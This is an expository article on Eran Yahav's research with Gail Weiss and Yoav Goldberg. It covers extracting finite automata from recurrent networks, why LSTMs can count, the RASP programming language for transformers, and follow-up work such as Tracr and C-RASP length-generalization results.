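# Eran Yahav on formal languages for understanding how transformers compute

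## From program analysis to automata for recurrent networks

Eran Yahav is a computer scientist at the Technion in Haifa who works on programming languages and, since 2018, on what neural networks compute. A neural network learns its behavior from examples and stores it as long lists of numbers that nobody can read like a program. With his student Gail Weiss and Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University, Yahav looked for exact descriptions of these networks using the theory of formal languages and the abstract machines that recognize them, an old branch of theoretical computer science. Their first papers were about recurrent networks, which were then standard for processing text, and later ones were about transformers, the networks behind today's large language models.

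Yahav came to this work from program analysis and verification, which use methods for establishing facts about every possible run of a program without running it. According to the Technion, he earned his first degree there in 1996 and his doctorate at Tel Aviv University in 2005, and worked at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center from 2004 to 2010 before returning to the Technion, where he is a professor. He received the Robin Milner Young Researcher Award in 2020, according to a biography from the research institute INSAIT, and he co-founded the AI coding company Tabnine.

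### Languages, automata and networks

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as all strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row, or all strings of correctly nested brackets. The simplest machine for deciding whether a string belongs to such a set is the deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It has a fixed number of states, including one starting state and some accepting states. It reads the string symbol by symbol, and the current state and symbol determine the next state. The string belongs to the language if the DFA ends in an accepting state. For example, a DFA that checks whether a string has an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s needs four states, one for each combination of odd and even.

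A language is regular if some DFA recognizes it. The language of nested brackets is not regular, because a DFA would have to remember how many brackets are still open, and that number has no upper limit.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) also reads a string one symbol at a time. Its state is a vector of perhaps a hundred real numbers, rather than one of a finite list of states. At each step, a function with learned weights computes the new vector from the old one and the next symbol: hₜ = R(xₜ, hₜ₋₁). A classifier then accepts or rejects the string based on the last vector. The two common kinds of RNN, the LSTM and the GRU, differ in how they compute the update. Either way, the network is a deterministic state machine, possibly with infinitely many states. If most of those states are interchangeable, a small DFA can replace the whole network.

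Transformers don't fit this description well because they don't carry a state vector along the string. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention heads let every position take a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. This mismatch later led Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav to RASP, a programming language for transformers, but until 2020 they worked almost entirely on recurrent networks.

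### Extracting an automaton from a trained network

Attempts to extract automata from RNNs go back to the 1990s. In 1996 Christian Omlin and Lee Giles divided each dimension of the state vector into equal intervals and treated each resulting box as one state. Their networks' state vectors had eight dimensions, but with 50, even two intervals per dimension would give 2⁵⁰ boxes. Other researchers clustered the vectors instead, but they also had to fix the partition in advance and could not tell if it was too coarse.

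In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) let the partition grow during extraction. They started from L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown regular language from a teacher, and used the trained network as the teacher. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed DFA is correct, and if it is not, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a string the DFA misclassifies.

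L* maintains a table whose rows are prefixes and whose columns are suffixes. Each cell records whether the prefix followed by the suffix belongs to the language. L* treats prefixes with identical rows as leading to the same state, since no suffix tried so far distinguishes them. Once the table gives every state a consistent next state for every symbol, L* proposes the smallest DFA that fits the table. A counterexample adds a new suffix that separates prefixes whose rows had been identical, and the process repeats.

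Membership queries are easy here: one runs the string through the network. Equivalence queries are the hard part, because there are infinitely many strings to check. The method answers them with an abstraction, a division of the space of state vectors into regions, each of which serves as one state. At the start the whole space is a single region. The algorithm explores the abstraction and the proposed DFA side by side, shorter strings before longer ones, and records which DFA state goes with which region. It watches for two kinds of conflict:

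- The network and the DFA classify a string differently. That string is a counterexample, and L* receives it.
- Two strings lead to the same region but to different DFA states. Since the DFA is minimal, some suffix makes those two states give different answers. The algorithm appends this suffix to both strings and runs them through the network. If the DFA is wrong about either, L* has its counterexample. If the DFA is right about both, the region has lumped together vectors that behave differently, and the algorithm splits it.

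A split normally adds only one region, and a support vector machine (a standard classifier) draws its boundary around the offending vector. The first split is much rougher, cutting along the ten dimensions in which the vectors differ most, because otherwise the procedure too readily accepts a tiny, wrong automaton. For the same reason, the user supplies one accepted and one rejected string at the start. The process ends when the exploration finishes without a conflict, or when time runs out, in which case the latest DFA is the result.

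The scheme is a form of abstraction refinement, a technique from program verification. A verifier replaces a program's state space with a small abstract one, looks for errors there, and checks each against the real program; a false alarm shows where the abstraction is too coarse. According to his Technion page, Yahav had earlier worked on a variant, a project called Saint, in which both the abstraction and the concurrent program could change until the proof succeeded. In the extraction method the network stays fixed, while the abstraction and the proposed automaton change. Every counterexample is therefore a string on which the network differs from the DFA. Every state of the final DFA reflects a difference in the network's behavior on actual strings, so a large DFA means a complicated network.

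### What the extraction found

The easiest test used the seven Tomita grammars, small regular languages over 0 and 1 that had long served as benchmarks, needing at most five states each. Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU on each and recovered the correct automaton every time, in under two seconds. They then tested random ten-state automata over three letters. With a 30-second limit, the DFAs extracted from GRUs agreed with their networks on about 99.9% of strings of length 1,000, and most had ten or eleven states. Omlin and Giles's method, given 1,000 seconds on the same networks, completed no DFAs and often passed 60,000 states. Across a wider set of 54 random languages, the new method recovered the exact automaton behind the training data 36 times and once stopped far too early, at two states.

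Balanced brackets, mixed with the letters a to z, were harder because no DFA can recognize that language exactly. The training strings had brackets nested up to 11 deep. With each counterexample, L* extended its automaton by one level of nesting, and in 400 seconds the extracted automata reached depth 8. Near the end of the GRU run, the method also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though the network had classified all of its roughly 44,000 training strings correctly. When random sampling supplied the counterexamples instead, L* reached only depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM.

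The most telling result came from a failed extraction, which exposed errors in a network but did not describe it accurately. An LSTM had learned to recognize simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. L* eventually proposed a DFA with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the next round of refinement timed out. Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent" and conclude that one should read test-set scores with extreme caution.

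The extraction method has two main limits. L* tolerates no noise, so when a network's behavior is complicated, the automaton keeps growing until time runs out. Even when the DFA and the abstraction agree, both may be wrong about the network, because they are compared only under the current division of the network's state space into regions.

A real guarantee would be hard to obtain. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) studied networks that assign probabilities to strings. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than a given amount on some string up to a given length, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. They argue that the result carries over to LSTMs, GRUs and networks of finite precision. For general networks with the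 common ReLU activation and unlimited precision, exact equivalence is undecidable. The NP-hardness proof, however, compares a trivial network that ignores its own state with an elaborate nondeterministic automaton, so it leaves open how hard the comparison is for the small deterministic automata that L* produces.

### From yes-or-no answers to probabilities

After each prefix, a language model gives a probability for every possible next symbol, including the end of the string, rather than accepting or rejecting. The corresponding automaton is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton, in which every state has such a distribution. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted L* to extract one.

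L* cannot do this unchanged, because an RNN may produce a slightly different distribution after every prefix, and each would become a separate state. The adapted algorithm therefore treats two rows of the table as equal when no entry differs by more than a tolerance t, usually 0.1. Each entry is the probability of a string's last symbol given the symbols before it. The algorithm uses these instead of whole-string probabilities, which shrink toward zero as strings grow and would make all long strings look alike.

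Equality within the tolerance t is not transitive. With t = 0.1, 0.50 matches 0.58 and 0.58 matches 0.66, but 0.50 does not match 0.66. So the algorithm first forms provisional clusters of similar rows, then splits them until all rows in a cluster match one another and each symbol leads from a cluster to only one next cluster. It answers equivalence queries by sampling up to 500 strings each from the network and the automaton, instead of using an abstraction as before. Whenever the algorithm is stopped, the automaton's predictions will be within t of the network's after every prefix in the table.

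The comparison was mainly with spectral extraction, which builds a weighted automaton by factoring a matrix of string probabilities, and with n-gram models, which predict the next symbol from the last n−1 symbols alone. The table gives the share of positions at which each model's most likely next symbol differed from the RNN's. Weiss and colleagues designed three of the languages so that no bounded window of preceding symbols is enough to predict the next one. The others come from SPiCe, a sequence-prediction competition.

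| Language | Adapted L* | Spectral | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-state cycle | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| Five-state cycle | 0.0% | 0.2% | 12.0% |
| Parity of 0s and 1s | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| SPiCe 0 | 8.4% | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| SPiCe 1 | 9.3% | 31.9% | 33.7% |
| SPiCe 2 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 3 | 32.7% | 46.6% | 46.0% |
| SPiCe 4 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 9 | 50.3% | 30.3% | 12.3% |
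| SPiCe 14 | 44.2% | 53.1% | 7.9% |

On the three purpose-built languages, the algorithm recovered the target's exact structure, with nine, five and four states. On the six harder SPiCe sets, three of which appear in the table, n-grams did much better. In much real data, the next symbol depends mostly on the last few, and a big table of recent contexts captures that better than an automaton that hits its size limit before reaching equivalence. The results also depend on the tolerance t. On SPiCe 1 with t = 0.1, the algorithm accepted a single-state automaton with an error of 37.6%; the 9.3% in the table needed t = 0.05 and 152 states. Because the method uses only the model's probabilities, it also applies to transformers, though Weiss and colleagues note that the analogy with automata then no longer holds.

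### Why an LSTM can count and a GRU cannot

The bracket experiment raises the question of which recurrent networks behave like finite automata and which can compute more. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that an RNN can simulate any Turing machine, but only with infinitely precise numbers and unlimited time, so their result is of little help here. Their construction stores a stack in the digits of one number, and 32-bit arithmetic has room for only about 15 items. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) asked what RNNs can compute when precision is finite and the network takes one step per symbol.

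The answer lies in one line of each update rule. For a single dimension, let pₜ be the new value that the network proposes at step t, which a squashing function confines to the range from −1 to 1. The LSTM updates its memory cell c, and the GRU its state h, as follows:

LSTM: cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·pₜ

GRU: hₜ = zₜ·hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ)·pₜ

The gates f, i and z are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the input and its previous state. In the LSTM the two gates are independent. Set both to 1, let p be +1 on reading an a and −1 on reading a b, and c holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. In the GRU the two coefficients always add up to 1, so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the proposal. Both lie between −1 and 1, and so does their average. At finite precision there are only finitely many values in that range, which makes the GRU a finite automaton.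 It can imitate counting over a short range, but for that it must hold its gates at exact intermediate values, whereas the LSTM's counter needs them only at their extremes, where training can easily push them and keep them. (The LSTM's counter is unbounded only as an idealization: adding 1 to a 32-bit number stops having any effect at about 16.8 million.)

An LSTM can act as a counter machine, a finite automaton with a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Such a machine recognizes aⁿbⁿ, the strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and also aⁿbⁿcⁿ. It cannot recognize palindromes, because it would need a different configuration for each of the 2ⁿ possible first halves of length n, and with k counters it can reach only about (2n+1)ᵏ configurations for each of its states.

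Weiss and colleagues tested whether training finds the counter, using networks with ten dimensions and examples of aⁿbⁿ up to n = 100. The LSTM classified correctly up to n = 256. The GRU failed within its training range, where from n = 39 it also accepted strings with one b too many. On random test strings that were balanced or slightly off balance, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. In a plot of the LSTM's memory, some dimensions rise through the a's and fall through the b's. The LSTM had learned the right algorithm but executed it imprecisely. Its gates never quite reach 1, so the counter may go up by 0.99 and down by 0.98, and the accumulated error eventually makes it fail.

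*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, including Yahav, 2020) extended the comparison to more architectures, using two criteria. The first is memory, measured by how the number of configurations a network can reach grows with the length of the input. The second is rational recurrence, which requires that weighted finite automata, which multiply weights along each path and add up the paths, can compute every element of the state. The GRU has constant memory and is rational. The QRNN, a faster relative of the LSTM whose gates depend only on the last few symbols, can count and is still rational. The LSTM can also count but is not rational, because it can consult its counter while counting. The proofs concern idealized "saturated" networks, whose gates are fully open or shut, but training experiments largely matched the predictions, including after an error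 in the paper's QRNN was corrected. An appendix shows that a single layer of saturated attention is like the LSTM in that its memory grows with the logarithm of the input length and it is not rational.

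## RASP, a programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a small programming language, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), to fill the role for transformers that automata fill for RNNs.

Each layer of a transformer takes a sequence of vectors, one per position, and outputs another sequence of the same length. RASP treats these sequences as the variables of a program and the layers as its operations. It describes the transformer encoder, in which every position can read from every other. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input.

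### The language

A RASP program works with sequences, which have one value for each of the n input positions, and with n × n matrices of true and false values. It starts from two sequences, `tokens` and `indices`. For the input "hey", `tokens` is [h, e, y] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2]. Elementwise operations apply to each position separately, so `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3] and `tokens == "e"` gives [F, T, F].

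Information moves between positions only through a pair of operations, select and aggregate. Select compares a value at each reading position with a value at every position it might read from, and produces a matrix called a selector that is true wherever the comparison holds. Aggregate then averages the values of a sequence in the selected columns for each row of the selector.

For example, `select(indices, indices, <)` lets each position read from the positions before it. Aggregating [1, 2, 3] with this selector gives [0, 1, 1.5]. The first position selects nothing and gets the default value 0, the second gets 1, and the third gets the average of 1 and 2. When a row selects exactly one position, aggregate copies the value, so the value can be a letter.

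The last operation, selector_width, counts the true entries in each row of a selector. Each piece of the language corresponds to a part of the transformer:

| RASP | Result | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| tokens | the input symbols | vectors that represent the symbols |
| indices | 0, 1, 2, … | vectors that represent the positions |
| elementwise operations | a new value at each position | feed-forward network |
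| select | a true/false matrix | the scores that decide where an attention head reads |
| aggregate | averages of selected values | the head's weighted average |
| selector_width | the number of positions selected | one or two heads, then a feed-forward network |

### Two programs by hand

Reversing a string takes two lines:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
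```

For "hey" the length is 3, so `length - indices - 1` is [2, 1, 0]. Position 0 therefore reads from position 2, position 1 from itself, and position 2 from position 0:

| Reading position | h | e | y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | F | F | T | y |
| 1 | F | T | F | e |
| 2 | T | F | F | h |

RASP has to compute the length with attention because it is not one of the two starting sequences. Every position reads from all positions and averages a sequence that has 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. The inverse of that average is the length. For "hey", the average of [1, 0, 0] is 1/3, so the length is 3.

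The second program, a histogram, tells each position how often its token occurs in the input:

```
same_token = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same_token)
```

For "hello" the selector and its widths are:

| | h | e | l | l | o | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | T | F | F | F | F | 1 |
| e | F | T | F | F | F | 1 |
| l | F | F | T | T | F | 2 |
| l | F | F | T | T | F | 2 |
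| o | F | F | F | F | T | 1 |

An attention head averages and cannot add up a row directly, so selector_width uses the same trick as the length:

1. One head reads from the matching positions and also from position 0, and averages a signal that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. For "hello" this gives [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2].
2. Inverting each number and subtracting 1 gives [0, 1, 2, 2, 1]. This is the number of matches, leaving out position 0.
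3. A second head checks whether position 0 was itself a match, giving [1, 0, 0, 0, 0]. The sum is [1, 1, 2, 2, 1].

If every input begins with a special start marker, position 0 never needs counting and one head is enough. Weiss and colleagues suggest this may be one reason trained transformers often attend to separator tokens. Others had interpreted that attention as a way of doing nothing.

### From a program to layers and heads

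Tracing what each step depends on gives the size of a transformer that could run the program. Each aggregate becomes an attention head in a later layer than everything it depends on. Elementwise operations go into the feed-forward part of the earliest layer where their inputs are ready, so they add no layers. Two aggregates in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selector. Reversal needs two layers with one head each, because the flip selector depends on the length, which the first layer computes.

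A larger example is double-histogram, which asks how many distinct tokens occur as often as the token at each position. In "aaabbccdef" only a occurs three times, so each a gets 1. Both b and c occur twice and get 2, and d, e and f get 3. With a start marker, the program has three steps that need attention:

1. Count how often each token occurs.
2. Mark the first occurrence of each token, by checking whether an earlier position holds the same one.
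3. Let each position select the first occurrences of all tokens with the same count as its own, and take the width.

Each step takes one head. The first two steps depend only on the input, so they share a layer. The third needs the results of both, so it goes in a second layer, for a total of two layers and three heads.

These numbers are upper bounds, since a cleverer program might need fewer. The program is also only a plan for a transformer, because Weiss and colleagues considered producing the weights beyond the scope of their work. Tracr, a compiler that does produce them, followed two years later.

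### Testing the predicted sizes

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks: reversal, sorting, the histogram with and without a start marker, double-histogram, most-freq, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2. Most-freq lists the distinct tokens from most to least frequent. In Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, which use one and two kinds of bracket respectively, the transformer labels every prefix as balanced, unbalanced but possible to complete, or already illegal. For each task they trained four transformers on 50,000 strings of up to 100 symbols. The best of the four passed 99.5% accuracy on every task except most-freq, where it reached 96.0%.

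They then tried smaller transformers to see how tight the bounds were. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent. In the last column, the transformer has one fewer layer but twice as many heads and twice the vector width, to make up for the lost capacity.

| Task | Predicted layers and heads | Predicted size | One head fewer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, doubled width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
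| Histogram, no marker | 1 layer, 2 heads | 99.9 | 91.9 | – | – |
| Reverse | 2 layers, 1 head each | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Double-histogram | 2 layers, up to 2 heads each | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Most-freq | 3 layers, up to 2 heads each | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Sort | 2 layers, 1 head each | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Dyck-1 | 2 layers, 1 head each | 99.3 | – | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Dyck-2 | 3 layers, 1 head each | 99.7 | – | 98.8 | 94.1 |

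Reversal supports the method best, and RASP shows why one layer fails at it. An attention score depends on only two positions, and in the first layer neither yet contains the string's length. The evidence from double-histogram is weaker because doubling the width recovers much of the lost accuracy. Removing a layer hardly reduced accuracy on the bracket tasks, although the error on Dyck-1 grew from 0.7% to 3.1%.

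Sorting needed one layer fewer than predicted because the transformers learned a different algorithm. The RASP program works for any alphabet, but the test used only 100 symbols. One head that attends evenly to the whole input can compute how many times each symbol occurs. Each position can then determine its output from these counts. For example, if the input has three a's and two b's, positions 0 to 2 get a and positions 3 and 4 get b. Weiss and colleagues found nearly uniform attention in the single-layer sorters, which fits this explanation.

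In most of the other tasks, too, the trained attention did not match the program. The clear exception was the histogram with a start marker, whose single head attended to the matching tokens and the marker, as in the RASP program. Reversal matched in part: the second layer's attention matched the flip selector, but the first layer favored the last position instead of attending evenly to all positions. That may be a shortcut, since the index of the last position already gives the length. A transformer with the predicted number of layers has therefore not necessarily learned the program behind the prediction.

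The third experiment tested whether a transformer could run the program at all. For double-histogram, sort and most-freq, Weiss and colleagues penalized any difference between the transformer's attention and the program's selectors during training. The three transformers reached 99.9%, 99.0% and 99.9% accuracy, with attention patterns that resembled the program's. Without the penalty, the most-freq transformer had reached only 96.0%, but it had also trained for only 100 epochs (passes through the training data) rather than 250. So a transformer can often run a RASP program that it would not learn from ordinary training.

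### Sorting and sparse attention

Full attention scores all n² pairs of positions, which takes a lot of computation for long inputs. Sparse variants allow only some of the pairs, often a number proportional to n. In RASP, that means forcing certain entries of every selector to be false. Weiss and colleagues argued that this restriction makes transformers less expressive, using sorting as their example. Their RASP program counts how many tokens belong before each token, which gives the token's destination, and then uses a second selector to move it there. Since sorting takes at least on the order of n log n operations, they concluded that a transformer restricted to fewer operations must lose some expressive power.

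The n log n bound does not justify this conclusion. It covers only algorithms that compare items two at a time, whereas a transformer can also average values and apply other functions to them. The single-layer sorters in their own experiment counted symbols without comparing them. For a fixed alphabet, counting doesn't need n² pairs either, because one hub position could read from all the others and pass the counts back to them, using about 2n pairs over two layers. Even if a transformer could only compare items, n log n would be the wrong figure for one of fixed depth, because the comparisons would have to happen in a few parallel rounds. The best method reported in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (2020) needs about n^(1+1/k) comparisons for k rounds, or n^1.5 for two.

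However, Yun, Chang and colleagues (2020) proved in *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough* that transformers with only about n connections per layer can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. The main condition is that information can travel between all positions over several layers. But the theorem fixes the input length n and allows any number of layers, so it does not settle what a transformer of fixed depth can do as inputs grow.

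*Big Bird* (2020) gives a sounder argument for that case than the one from sorting. Its task is to find the furthest vector from each of the n vectors in a sequence. Full attention can do this in a constant number of layers, but attention with roughly n connections needs nearly n layers, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. So Weiss and colleagues were probably right that sparse attention loses power at a fixed depth, though their argument doesn't show it.

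### The order of sublayers

Weiss and colleagues also used RASP to explain an experiment in which Ofir Press, Noah Smith and Omer Levy rearranged the attention and feed-forward sublayers of language models. Moving feed-forward sublayers toward the input made the models worse, but moving attention sublayers toward the input and feed-forward sublayers toward the output improved the models, as long as the two kinds still alternated in the middle.

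In RASP, repeated elementwise operations are of little use before the first aggregate, because each position has only its own token and index to work with. Early attention gives later operations more information. The explanation is plausible, but Weiss and colleagues fitted it to a known result and did not test it on new arrangements. It also predicts only which order should work better, not by how much.

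### Brackets, parity and hard attention

RASP seemed to contradict an earlier impossibility proof about nested brackets. The RASP program for one kind of bracket is simple. Each position counts the opening and closing brackets so far, and a second layer checks whether the difference was ever negative.

With several kinds of bracket, the program must also find each closing bracket's partner. It computes the nesting depth of every bracket and numbers the brackets at each depth from left to right. The partner of a closing bracket is the bracket just before it at the same depth. In "()[]" all four brackets have depth 1 and are numbered 1 to 4, so the partner of the "]" is bracket 3, the "[". This takes four layers with at most two heads each, regardless of the number of kinds of bracket. Weiss and colleagues concluded that transformers can recognize Dyck-k for every k, and said they were the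 first to show it.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, had proved that transformers with hard attention cannot recognize even Dyck-1, the language of balanced brackets of one type. In hard attention, each head reads only from the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that one can fix a small share of the input symbols so that every head attends to them. The output then depends on a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. This rules out recognizing Dyck-1 and also computing parity, whether a string has an even number of 1s, which depends on every symbol.

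The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of attention. A RASP selector can pick many positions, and the aggregate operation averages over all of them. This lets a program count the 1s in its input and compute parity by checking whether the number is even.

Real transformers use soft attention, which also averages, and Hahn found that changing one symbol in a string of length n then changes the final vector by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. This is harmless in RASP, since a program can multiply the average by the length to recover the exact count. In a neural network built from smooth functions, however, the difference between an even and an odd count shrinks as the string grows, and so does the network's confidence. Chiang and Cholak (2022) got around this obstacle in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* by constructing a transformer that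 recognizes parity with perfect accuracy and uses layer normalization, a standard rescaling of each vector, to keep its confidence high.

*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey that Gail Weiss co-wrote, cites experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity even for strings of 2 to 50 symbols. A short RASP program for a task therefore does not imply that training will find a solution. The survey also credits the construction for Dyck-k to Shunyu Yao and colleagues. It notes that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav discuss how RASP relates to transformers in the RASP paper but "do not prove any relationship".

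### Where RASP and transformers differ

RASP is stronger than a real transformer mainly because of its elementwise operations, which the paper does not meaningfully restrict. Weiss and colleagues justify this with the classic theorem that a large enough feed-forward network can approximate practically any function. But a given transformer has a fixed size, while RASP programs compute with exact values on inputs of any length.

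Taken literally, this freedom makes RASP far too powerful. Suppose the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and a 1 at position i contributes 2ⁱ. A single head can average these values and also find the length. Multiplying the average by the length gives a number that encodes the whole string, and an elementwise function of that number and the length could decide any formal language. This resembles Siegelmann and Sontag's construction for RNNs and is just as unrealistic. The layer counts are therefore informative only when the elementwise steps are simple, as they are in the paper's programs.

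Selectors are also idealized. Programs can combine them freely with "and" and "or", which according to the survey has no clear parallel in transformers. Even a simple comparison may need vectors that grow with the input. In slides from a later talk, Weiss and colleagues represent "at or before this position" with vectors that have one entry per position.

RASP's selectors are weaker than real attention heads because they are all or nothing. A real head can give one position 70% of the weight and another 20%, or pick out whichever position scores highest. Picking the highest-scoring position would help the bracket program, since the partner of a closing bracket is the last opening bracket before it at the same depth. Weiss and colleagues therefore added a theoretical operation, select_best, which keeps only the highest-scoring position among those selected. It removes the need to number the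 brackets and shortens the program from four layers to three. The prediction for Dyck-2 in the experiments relies on select_best, so it does not follow from RASP as they defined it.

RASP also describes a single pass through the network. A chatbot runs its transformer once for every token it writes and can use its earlier output as working notes. According to the survey, these notes greatly increase what it can compute. RASP can express only solutions that a person already knows how to write down. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to program a strong language model or a translation system in it, because nobody can write one in any programming language.

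## What other researchers built on RASP

In 2021 RASP was mainly a way of reasoning about transformers on paper. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav could use a RASP program to work out the size of a transformer that could run it, but they did not produce the transformer's weights or recover a program from a trained transformer. Other researchers have since done both. They have also used dialects of RASP to predict length generalization, a model's success on inputs longer than any it was trained on. Yahav is not an author of any of this later work.

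### Tracr: from a program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformers, for interpretability research. Researchers in this field try to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, but they usually cannot check their explanations because nobody knows which algorithm a trained network uses. They can check them on a compiled transformer, whose algorithm is known in advance.

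Tracr works in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph with one node per operation.
2. It lists every value that each variable could take. The list is finite because the user fixes the alphabet and the maximum input length.
3. It turns each node into a piece of network. An elementwise operation becomes a feed-forward block, which works as a lookup table for symbols and as a piecewise linear approximation for numbers. A select and its aggregate become an attention head.
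4. It assigns the pieces to layers so that each comes after everything it depends on. The result is correct but sometimes deeper than necessary.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the vector that passes from layer to layer, so that no two variables overlap.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The second step also makes RASP's unrealistically powerful elementwise operations manageable, since any function on a finite list of values fits in a table. Tracr does not accept the whole language. It requires a start marker and does not allow programs to combine selectors with "and" or "or". Lindner and colleagues still compiled programs for all the tasks in the 2021 paper after rewriting a few of them. The original sorting program, for instance, uses a combined selector to break ties between equal values, while their version adds a small multiple of the position to each value.

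A researcher can test an interpretability method by applying it to the compiled transformer and comparing the resulting explanation with the program. Arthur Conmy and colleagues used Tracr this way to evaluate an automatic method for finding circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behavior.

### Making the test models more realistic

Compiled weights are sparser than trained ones and give each variable its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions (superposition). An interpretability method might therefore work on compiled transformers but fail on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this and treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

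They also made their models more realistic by compressing them. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that maps the vectors into fewer dimensions. A program that computes the fraction of x's so far needed 14 dimensions when compiled but only 6 after compression. The compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but its internal vectors no longer matched the original's, so the program was no longer an exact description of the model. The model had apparently switched from using a separate dimension for each target position to representing the position as a single number.

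In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) learned programs from data instead of writing the algorithm beforehand. They modified the transformer so that its variables and attention choices could become discrete, trained a relaxed version, and converted the result into a Python program that a person can annotate or step through with a debugger. The method works only for transformers with this design.

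Thurnherr and Riesen tried to reverse the compiler in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) by training a model to recover RASP code from compiled weights. Because those weights come from RASP programs, success would not show that ordinary training produces similar weights.

### Short programs and long inputs

In 2024 Hattie Zhou and colleagues used RASP to study length generalization. They conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones if the task has a short program in RASP-L, a restricted dialect of RASP. The intuition is that a RASP program works at every length, so if such a program is the simplest way to fit the short examples, a transformer that learns it will also be right on long inputs.

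Copying illustrates the difference. If every symbol in a string is distinct, a transformer can find the symbol it has just written in the input and output the one that followed it. If symbols repeat, the last symbol written may match several places in the input, which makes the task much harder. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, 2026) trained transformers on both tasks with inputs of up to 50 symbols. On inputs of 101 to 150 symbols, accuracy was about 99% for distinct symbols and 0% for repeated ones.

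To turn the conjecture into something provable, researchers needed an exact definition of the allowed programs. Many of them now use C-RASP, or counting RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. Its statements are true or false at each position. A basic statement checks which symbol is at the position, and statements can be combined with "and" and "not". The expression #[P] counts the positions so far at which P is true, and a program can compare weighted sums of such counts. Two lines are enough to recognize balanced brackets of one kind:

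```
too_many_closed = #[")"] > #["("]
balanced = (#["("] = #[")"]) and (#[too_many_closed] = 0)
```

The string is balanced if the second line is true at the last position. Parity has no C-RASP program, because C-RASP can only compare sums of counts and, unlike RASP, cannot check whether a count is even. This fits transformers' repeated failure to learn parity.

In 2025 Xinting Huang, Yang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues describe this learner in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). It is given the correct answers for all inputs up to some length, and it picks a transformer that fits them all from a restricted class with limited precision, favoring simpler ones. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, the chosen transformer also works on longer inputs, provided the training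 inputs are long enough. A variant of C-RASP with some operations on positions covers transformers that have a learned vector for each position.

Real training does not search for a simple, perfect fit, so the theorem does not guarantee its results. The theorem's predictions have still held up well. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports experiments on transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages in C-RASP and fell with length for languages outside it.

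### What the theory leaves open

The 2025 theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be. In 2026 Andy Yang, Pascal Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no general method can compute a sufficient length from the size of the program, as Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. The learner can rule out a wrong program only by seeing a string on which that program differs from the right one. For C-RASP as a whole, no computable function of program size bounds the length of the shortest such string.

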